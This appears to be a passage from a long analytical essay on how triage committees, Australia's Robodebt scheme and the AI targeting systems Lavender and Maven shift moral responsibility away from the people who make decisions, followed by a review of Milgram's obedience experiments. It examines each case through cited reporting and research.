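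After a strike that killed a child, a crew with the voice could conclude that the system had failed, whereas a crew in a proper debriefing would also have to ask whether it had missed something and whether to correct the official report. The Air Force surveys counted symptoms, so they could not be used to distinguish the two approaches. Researchers would also have to count how often crews aborted a shot, disputed an identification or reported a civilian death. If those numbers fell along with the distress while the targets and the rules stayed the same, the crews would probably have lost some of their restraint.

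## Scoring rules in hospitals and automated debts in welfare offices

Blair and House wanted drone crews to take more responsibility for the people they kill. By contrast, in March 2020, when American hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, two doctors and a nurse proposed that a committee decide which Covid-19 patients would lose theirs, so that the staff treating them would not have to. By then, Australian welfare officials had taken their own staff out of deciding who owed the government money. They did it to cut spending, and the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, distressed many of the staff.

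### Deciding who loses a ventilator

A patient who depends completely on a ventilator usually dies within minutes of losing it. Doctors often withdraw ventilators, normally because the patient or family has asked them to or because the doctors think further treatment is futile. Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020), in *The Toughest Triage*, point out that neither reason applies when a hospital needs the machine for somebody else, since the patient may want to live and may have some chance of surviving. Truog and his colleagues feared that withdrawing ventilators for this reason would cause some clinicians "debilitating and disabling distress", and cited a report of Italian doctors weeping in hospital hallways over the choices they would have to make.

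Their solution was a triage committee of volunteers, all respected clinicians, who would "buffer" the staff treating the patient. The committee would choose who got a ventilator and explain the decision to the family. A separate team skilled in palliative care would withdraw the ventilator. The patient's own doctors and nurses would remain advocates and could appeal the committee's decision.

Truog and colleagues proposed that the committee speak to the family because they expected a doctor who knew the family to try to comfort them by saying, falsely, that a ventilator would have been futile. They worried that such stories would destroy public trust. The proposal also relieves clinicians of a painful conversation.

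Truog and colleagues also liked that a committee spreads the burden of the choice among its members. Bandura would call this diffusion of responsibility, which he describes as a way of silencing one's conscience, but they recommend it as a way of protecting people who have to make a terrible choice.

American states gave similar reasons. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 26 state guidelines recommended triage committees. The states openly said they wanted to reduce the moral distress of clinicians caring directly for patients, make decisions objective, and keep doctors from having divided loyalties. The other 11 guidelines did not discuss who should decide.

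Some of the relief was legal rather than moral. *Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, a South African paper, argued that committees would reduce clinicians' angst and that sharing legal responsibility would ease a widespread fear of prosecution. *Ethics Education in COVID-19* quotes one group of American medical students who discussed the problem in a class. They wrote that "the burden of guilt needs to be taken away" from the treating physician, and asked for an "automatic calculation of risk scores".

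### How the organ-failure score ranks patients

Many of these plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, to score patients. Doctors rate six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and add up the ratings for a total between 0 and 24. Patients with higher totals are, on average, more likely to die. The two invented patients below both need a ventilator, and their lungs are equally bad.

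| Organ system | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Low oxygen despite help with breathing | 3 | The same | 3 |
| Blood clotting | Normal platelets | 0 | Platelets slightly low | 1 |
| Liver | Normal | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| Circulation | Low blood pressure, no drugs needed | 1 | Needs a small dose of noradrenaline | 3 |
| Brain | Slightly confused | 1 | Slightly confused | 1 |
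| Kidneys | Normal | 0 | Moderately impaired | 2 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **10** |

New York's 2015 guidelines use the score in the second of three steps. A triage officer or committee, with no part in treating the patient, first excludes people with conditions such as irreversible shock. Patients with a score below 7 have the highest priority, those with 8 to 11 come next, and those above 11 do not get a ventilator while the shortage lasts. If the hospital has one ventilator, patient A gets it. If it has two, patient B gets the other, but the committee checks patient B's score again after 48 hours. If the score is still 10, patient B can lose the ventilator to a newcomer with a better chance of survival. When several patients have the same priority, the guidelines call for a random choice.

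The score only estimates who is likely to survive. The New York planners made a moral choice when they decided to save as many lives as possible, and they could have favoured younger people or whoever came first. The arithmetic is simple enough that a clinician could mistake that choice for a medical one.

SOFA doesn't estimate a patient's risk of death very well. European intensive-care specialists designed it in the 1990s to describe how sick patients were, not to ration treatment. Raschke and colleagues (2021, *JAMA*) tested it on 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators, using their scores from before they were ventilated. A patient who died had a higher score than one who survived about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Age alone did better, at 66%. A committee relying on SOFA would often have taken a ventilator from someone who was no more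 likely to die than the person who received it.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined the records of more than 100,000 American hospital patients and found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. In their simulation, a plan based on the score wrongly kept about 9% of Black patients out of the highest-priority group. Part of the problem was the kidney rating, which depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Creatinine is often high in people with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Disability advocates objected to the brain rating because it depends on how well a patient speaks and moves. Someone with cerebral palsy may therefore get a higher score, and a lower priority, without being any sicker.

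Planners first called the rules "altered standards of care" and later "crisis standards of care", which the physician and journalist Sheri Fink describes as "more palatable" in *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care*. Her paper asks whether a problematic protocol is better than none, and there is a decent case that it is. Without a protocol, exhausted doctors would choose by impression, probably with biases of their own, and nobody could check their decisions afterwards. Researchers could show that SOFA was weak and unfair because states had published how they meant to use it. But a bad score can reassure the people who use it, and a committee that feels it has been objective has less reason to look for its flaws.

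### Where the clinicians' distress went

There is little direct evidence that triage committees relieve distress. Ontario and Alberta wrote triage frameworks but never enacted them. Even so, intensive-care staff interviewed for *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* said the thought of triage was frightening.

In Washington State, triage teams practised the decisions in simulations. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* reports that members found it hard to stop thinking about individual patients, and that the work could feel "antithetical" to their professional values. So a committee moves at least some of the distress onto its own members, as the gas vans moved it onto the men who opened the doors, although the committee members would be experienced volunteers.

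Clear rules seem to help some doctors. Several emergency doctors in *Experience of moral distress among doctors at emergency departments in Stockholm* said that stricter triage criteria had distressed them, but others thought that clear guidelines made decisions easier and protected them. But in interviews for *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak*, some doctors described a deep sense of injustice when selection criteria kept changing or colleagues interpreted them differently. One said he had felt like a judge playing God and had become "like a robot to survive."

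A committee could also distress the people it is supposed to protect. A nurse who believes her patient should keep the ventilator but can't overrule the committee is in almost exactly the position Jameton coined the term "moral distress" to describe. She still has to watch a decision she didn't make being carried out. The right to appeal is important because it lets her act on her objection.

### How Robodebt created false debts

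From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. When the recipient did not supply better information, the Department of Human Services spread the total evenly over the period, a method officials called income averaging.

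For example, a woman works for half the year and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer gives the whole year as her period of employment, so the system divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She therefore appears to have lied about her income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

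Suppose, to simplify the real rates, that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by A$450, so the system counts A$450 of each payment as a debt. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee", brings it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

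Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

### The checks that the department removed

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. In 2023, a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, described how the department dismantled this process. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces the Commission's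 overview.

The department now treated the tax figure as good enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

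In a 2015 trial, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

The Commission attributes the removal of staff to cost-cutting. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and involving staff was expensive.

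### What the staff saw, and what managers did about it

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Brisbane, had worked in the public service since 1984. In an interview for 7am's *The woman who exposed Robodebt* (2025), she remembered a senior manager announcing the change to her colleagues in 2015. They had always tried to avoid averaging and wondered how it could work. Managers also told officers not to look for evidence in files they could already open. Taylor said a thirty-second check would sometimes have stopped a false debt.

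Early in 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", and called this "a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She did not yet know that the scheme was unlawful. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes later submissions in which anonymous staff told the Commission that they and their bosses had known. Hindsight may have made these memories more definite, since the staff wrote after the government had given up the scheme, but Taylor's emails were written at the time.

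In January 2017 another worker told a journalist that officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes and did not address the false debts. The department publicly called the claims incorrect while it was introducing a manual check, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Throughout 2016, managers had reported record numbers of reviews and savings to the minister and left out staff concerns.

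When Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, assured staff that it had not changed how it calculated debts, Taylor wrote to her that she was "being misled". Campbell telephoned Taylor and arranged a call with two officials. Taylor explained the problems for about two hours, and then one official summed up her argument as being that the old process was slow and the new one would be quicker. The Canberra Times reports that officials assured Taylor they were considering her suggestions.

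Taylor also warned her colleagues that people would kill themselves. A team leader answered, "You're right, Colleen, but it's just gone too far." Weeks later she read in a newspaper about Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old florist who had killed himself while private debt collectors were pursuing him for a debt he did not owe. She retired in July 2017. The department then sent her a letter reminding her that she could go to prison for two years if she disclosed what she had learned at work.

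The head of the public service union told The Canberra Times that managers had ignored, silenced and sometimes threatened frontline workers. A welfare rights service told a parliamentary inquiry about a client with a brain injury whose debt recovery should have stopped during a review. Staff could see this on her record but could not override the automated process, according to evidence that barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces.

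The scheme ended in late 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020, but evidence from the Royal Commission led to another claim. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

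The payments were due before the end of 2026 and were to be tax-free (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August the company that funded the class action took a dispute over the payout to an appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### What follows from a scheme built to save money

Robodebt is poor evidence about tools that relieve moral distress, because there is no sign that anyone adopted it for that purpose. It doesn't seem to have had that effect either. Taylor and her colleagues had been proud of what they called "getting it right", and used to waive debts when people had made honest mistakes, but the new rules stopped this. *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, by Bill Shorten, reports that union officials told the Commission of low morale, absenteeism and high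 turnover in the department. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, so he had a political reason to stress the damage, but Taylor's account is consistent with his.

The case also doesn't show that software made staff callous. In the pilot and the first full version in 2015, staff handled cases by hand and still relied on the tax figures when people did not respond. Cauzzo's debt came from the first version, according to 7am. Officers like Taylor wanted to check, but managers told them not to, so the problem also differed from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

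Robodebt is better evidence about whether moral distress restrains harm. The staff received moral feedback, understood it and passed it on to the head of the department, but the debts kept going out. Their distress did not protect anyone because they had lost the authority to correct a file. The people who could still stop the scheme worked with counts of completed reviews and forecasts of savings, in which a false debt counted as a success. They had also arranged for fewer calls to come in, and it is impossible to say whether they would have stopped the scheme if they had spent a week answering the telephone.

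The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* blames a relatively small number of public servants who lacked the "courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". That may be fair to the officials who designed and ran the scheme, but it is plainly not true of Taylor.

### When it is acceptable to spare the decision-maker

Sparing clinicians distress looks more defensible than sparing welfare staff, partly because somebody has to choose between patients. If ten patients need ventilators and a hospital has eight, two will go without, however the doctors feel about it. But no welfare office had to bill a woman who owed nothing. When an institution can stop the harm, relieving its staff's distress may remove one of the pressures to do so.

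The triage plans also had open criteria, so anyone could read New York's cut-offs and object to them before any patient lost a ventilator. Robodebt's designers left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, and the department left it out of the debt notices. When outsiders worked out the method, officials defended it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

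An appeal makes relief safer if someone can use it. Robodebt formally allowed people to challenge a debt, and officials argued that the scheme was lawful because people could correct the figures. But people who appealed had to find old payslips, and officers could not use evidence already in the file. Under the plan Truog and colleagues proposed, the clinicians who know the patient best can appeal, and their distress may make them argue harder. Their appeal would have to come before the team withdraws the ventilator, because the patient is unlikely to survive long enough for a later one.

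Finally, someone must still answer for the result. The triage committee has to tell the family what it decided and why, so a body meant to act as a buffer receives unusually direct moral feedback. Having to explain the decision also makes it harder for the committee to blame the score. After Robodebt, the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not settle the cases of the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission until March 2026, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that two senior officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

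This comparison favours the hospitals, because their committees existed mostly on paper, while Robodebt ran for four years. In practice, a committee meeting for the tenth time in a night might read out the score and move on. To bring decision-makers closer to the people they affected, the Royal Commission recommended that senior executives spend time serving the public at the front line, where they would meet people who had been issued debts.

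## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armies have used software to speed up the choice of targets. In the Gaza war, Israeli intelligence officers used a system called Lavender, which marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, and on the first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Commanders wanted these systems for their speed, but one Israeli officer said that the machine "made it easier", so relief from moral distress may have been another effect.

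### From data to strike

Armies organise the work differently, but a planned strike usually goes through something like these steps:

1. Satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants supply raw information.
2. Analysts combine it and conclude that a building or a person is a military target.
3. Other officers review the intelligence, take legal advice and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.
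4. A commander decides whether to strike.
5. Planners choose a weapon and a unit. In the American system, one directorate turns the database of targets into a war plan and another turns the plan into orders for particular units, according to Defense One (2026).
6. After the strike, someone tries to find out what it hit.

Lavender and a related Israeli system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", belong to the second step. Lavender suggests people as targets, and Habsora suggests buildings. Maven covers more of the sequence. All three are decision-support systems, since a person formally decides whether to strike.

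Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that most earlier military technology either gave people better information or carried out a decision they had already made. Targeting software instead proposes the decision, faster than anyone can question it. Summers also notes that under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers "should we?" A score for how likely a man is to be a militant does not answer either question.

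### How Lavender marked people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used the Lavender system. They said the system learned from data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. Changing phones often, or belonging to a chat group with a known militant, could raise a person's score. The army chose a cut-off score, and people above it became potential targets.

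About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then approved general use of the lists. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), Abraham reports that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure he was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake.

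Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target came home, often to his family, as The Conversation also reports. The air force could then bomb the house. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, a figure Abraham repeated in a Democracy Now! interview. If 10% were marked by mistake, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or less than three working days for ten officers. At five minutes each, the same ten officers would have needed more than 300 hours apiece.

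These figures are rough. The system had marked 37,000 people at its peak, and the army did not strike all of them. The error rate came from one sample, and the true rate would change whenever someone moved the cut-off. Officers would also have caught some errors, but checking the target's sex could not catch a man who had the same name as a militant or was using a phone that a militant had given away. Abraham's sources mentioned both mistakes.

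The error rate also leaves out most of the people a strike might kill. If Lavender correctly identified a junior militant and the bomb killed him and 15 relatives and neighbours, the identification still counted as correct. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

### The Israeli military's account

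The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Abraham reports that in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that uses a list of known "dangerous" people to find others.

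A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes several layers of human review. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently and cannot rely on Lavender or Habsora alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then considers legal and humanitarian questions, estimates the harm to civilians from that strike, and decides whether to carry it out.

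The two accounts may conflict partly because one describes rules and the other describes practice. An analyst who looks at each name for 20 seconds formally satisfies a rule requiring analysts to review every name. The commander may also have taken much longer than the analyst, so 20 seconds was not necessarily all the human attention a target received. But the accounts contradict each other on civilian deaths, since the IDF maintains that officers assess each strike individually, while Abraham's sources described a fixed allowance of such deaths for a whole class of targets.

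Nobody outside the military can check the testimony, because the officers are anonymous. But there were six of them, and +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The IDF's explanation mostly describes what its procedures require, so the officers' testimony is probably better evidence of what people did in the first weeks of the war. It is weaker evidence of what happened later, and Abraham describes changes over time.

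Even on the IDF's account, an analyst identifies the target and a commander orders the strike. This division could relieve the moral distress of both, since neither does both jobs. It can catch errors if each person checks the previous person's work, but it can also let each assume that someone else has done the checking.

### "The machine did it coldly"

An intelligence officer who had used Lavender told Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

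This can be read as a description of a moral buffer, in which the officer found it easier to contribute to killings because software selected the targets. In Bandura's terms, that would be displacement of responsibility onto a machine. But the officer was also arguing that the software was fairer. A soldier grieving for a friend may want revenge, but that grief does not affect the software's score. An officer who honestly believed the machine was fairer would have a reason to feel better that was unrelated to avoiding blame.

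The argument is sound, but it overlooks the people who set the cut-off and decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. They had lived through the same attack. If they were vengeful, the software would still have applied their decisions to thousands of people. Abraham's sources said that the definition of a Hamas operative was broadened at times, and that commanders pressed them for more targets.

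One source remembered adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision. It apparently did not feel serious to him at the time, as one would expect if moral feedback had weakened, although commanders who shout for targets can have that effect without any software.

The officers also learned little about whom the strikes had killed. In earlier operations, the army had tried to establish this after each strike. Abraham's sources said that it dropped this step for junior militants, so officers heard only whether the building had been destroyed and then moved on to the next target. Drone crews who stay to watch a family collect the remains see far more of the harm they have done. The army could have kept the assessments and still used Lavender. It dropped them to save time,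 and so lost a way of learning how many of the people it had killed were among the 10% whom Lavender had misidentified.

The London Review of Books also quotes the officer's remark, and other writers have often repeated it, but it is one person's account of one period. The officers who spoke to Abraham used the same system, and they took some risk by telling a journalist about it. So they did get moral feedback, but apparently only after they had approved the targets.

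Abraham's sources said that the army had told them they could adopt Lavender's lists without a thorough check. Like the compliance officers at Robodebt, they worked under a policy that made checking unnecessary, and an officer who distrusted Lavender would have faced the same demand for targets. Automation bias may also have contributed to the 20-second checks, since experiments on overtrust suggest that people can rely too much on a machine's advice even when they are free to reject it.

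### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports, and helps staff find targets, rank them and plan strikes. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

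The platform also runs general-purpose language models. Summers reports that it ran Anthropic's Claude during the war. In a court filing quoted by Just Security, a Pentagon official said under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok chatbot had contributed to Maven workflows that helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

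These rates limit how much attention a senior commander could have given each strike. If one commander had reviewed all the first day's targets without sleeping, he would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The rates do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers can work at once and planners had prepared some targets long before the war.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, says AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco found that an American army corps using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. With the smaller staff, far fewer people see a target before the strike and have a chance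 to notice that something is wrong.

### The school at Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, the Arms Control Association gives more than 170, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives at least 175. All of these sources report that many or most of the dead were children. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

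President Donald Trump first said, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. Pentagon investigators then preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible.

The school building had once been part of an adjacent Iranian military base. Defense One reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, so the American data were at least ten years out of date. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, says that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school and that databases were not properly connected. The school was easy to find in a search of Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

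Reports disagree about AI's role in the school strike. Semafor's sources blamed people. Its article explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed site it had identified long before. But EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report, says that an internal Pentagon inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

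These reports may be compatible. If an old database listed the whole site as a base, software that ranked the database's entries could have recommended the school without making a new mistake. Staff who trusted the ranking might have felt less need to check a recent image. This is a guess, and the Pentagon has published no findings that confirm it. Public evidence does not establish that AI was a cause of the strike.

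American forces have also made deadly mistakes without such software. Crootof compares the strike on the school in Minab with the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. She argues that the Pentagon is responsible for preventable errors whatever tools it uses. More automation might have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically checking targets against a public service like Google Maps could flag such sites for a person to examine.

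There is no public evidence of how the people who approved the strike felt before or after it. They may have felt no distress beforehand, because as far as they knew they were attacking a military base. Planners choose a Tomahawk's target coordinates, and the sailors who launch it do not normally see the target. Even a conscientious officer could not have objected to bombing a school without knowing it was there. The note might have prompted an objection if it had reached someone with the authority to remove the target.

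### Inquiries and the September hearing

In March, members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. By July, investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers again called for the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished in late October.

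On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass laws, entered Abraham's article on Lavender into its record. The witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes, and none represented the Pentagon, so the hearing could not establish what had happened at Minab.

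The witnesses' warning matters because officials often answer criticism of targeting software by saying that a person makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had done so at Minab. He may well be right. Proposed rules on human control of weapons also tend to require a human decision. But a decision made in 20 seconds, or based on a ten-year-old description of the building, would still count as one.

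### Speed as the motive

Speed is a documented motive for both armies. Abraham found an early argument for speed in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in 2021 by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." It proposed a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets, and described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. The concern was time, but people who hesitate over a target also slow the process, so an army that removes the delay may remove some of the hesitation without meaning to.

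Israeli officials gave accuracy as a reason too. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets in large numbers. In the American case, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who also testified to the Lantos commission, told O'Connor that commanders used the systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible and that they confused speed and scale with victory.

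There is no similar evidence that anyone adopted Lavender or Maven to spare operators moral distress. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by an American defence institute, Lukas Filler reports that some advocates of autonomous weapons argue that commanders have a strong ethical reason to use machines that reduce the psychological strain on their own forces. He says this reasoning increasingly shapes defence policy. But a general argument for autonomous weapons is not evidence of why Israel built Lavender, and the officer who found the work easier was describing an effect of the technology rather than a reason for adopting it.

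### Filler's "moral car wash"

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, worries that AI can work as "a kind of moral car wash". A leader orders a killing, the order passes through layers of computation, confidence scores and validation, and the leader comes to experience it as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". The same layers divide the work among people who collect data, check classifications or approve recommendations, and each of them can think of the job as technical.

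Filler also thinks that a probability can make a strike seem like risk management. "This man scores 87" sounds more definite than "we think he is a militant, but we aren't sure", though both may rest on the same intelligence. The score is still uncertain, but only someone who knows how it works can see the doubt that might have made an officer hesitate.

The chapter makes a moral argument and does not measure what commanders feel. The Lavender case offers some support for that argument, since the officer who described the machine as cold seems to have felt the kind of relief the chapter describes. The Minab case fits less well, because the Pentagon had an obvious opportunity to blame software, yet Semafor's sources blamed people. The Pentagon is rapidly expanding its use of Maven, so it has some reason to protect the system's reputation, and it can do so by blaming whoever failed to update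 a database. Filler also allows for this, warning that senior leaders can plead ignorance while their subordinates are held accountable.

But Filler does not want armies to give up AI, and argues that a commander who rejects a system that would spare civilians, because the older method feels morally safer, also has to answer for the resulting deaths. Filler also argues that the technology could make it harder to escape blame. Human decisions in war are hard to reconstruct because people act on fear, fatigue and imperfect memories. A targeting system can record what information an officer had, which options they rejected and who gave approval. Filler writes that "an audit trail does not absolve a commander" but supplies evidence for holding the commander to account.

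This is a good argument. A log of approvals in Gaza could confirm or refute the claim about 20 seconds. At Minab, a log could show whether anyone had opened the analyst's note and how old the image on the screen was. Such logs would also have to cover senior decisions, including who set Lavender's cut-off and how many civilian deaths they allowed. Otherwise, they would mainly expose the junior officers who clicked "approve".

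Filler distinguishes between being able to trace a decision and holding someone accountable for it, and the software provides only the first. An officer has a reason to spend longer than 20 seconds on a name if he expects an outsider to read the log, but if he expects it to stay secret, he may find it reassuring because it proves that he followed the procedure.

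## Experiments on distance, delegation and AI advice

The Israeli officer who said that Lavender "made it easier" may have felt less responsible for the deaths, approved strikes that would otherwise have seemed wrong, or looked at each name less carefully. An interview can hardly separate these effects, but an experiment can, because researchers can give a machine to some people and not to others and measure each effect. In some of the experiments below, people felt less responsible but acted no worse, and in others they acted worse without any clear sign of feeling different. Writers often infer one of these effects from another, however. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a 2026 article about AI, states that people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm.

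### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, working mostly at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. He told each volunteer to give a man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was working for Milgram and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most of them with 40 people. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of these versions, with 740 volunteers, to find out which differences between them mattered.

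Four versions of Milgram's obedience experiment varied how close the victim was. When he sat in the next room and did not cry out, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to 450 volts. When they could hear him scream through the wall, 25 did. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when volunteers had to hold his hand on the shock plate. The screams alone made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that people hold back once they know they are causing pain. Being in the same room reduced the number, but it meant seeing the victim, hearing him better and being seen by him, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

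These numbers are imprecise. Milgram ran one version twice with the same procedure but different actors, and 26 volunteers gave the maximum shock the first time and 20 the second. A gap of six people can therefore come from the actors or from chance. The trend across all four distances is better supported, because Haslam and colleagues still found it after accounting for other differences between the versions.

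Dividing the task also had a large effect. In one version, the volunteer only read out the questions while someone working for Milgram gave the shocks. Of 40 volunteers, 37 continued to the end, the highest rate of obedience in the analysis. They were in much the same position as the prison guard who only strapped legs. Obeying was also easier for them than for the other volunteers, since they only had to keep reading.

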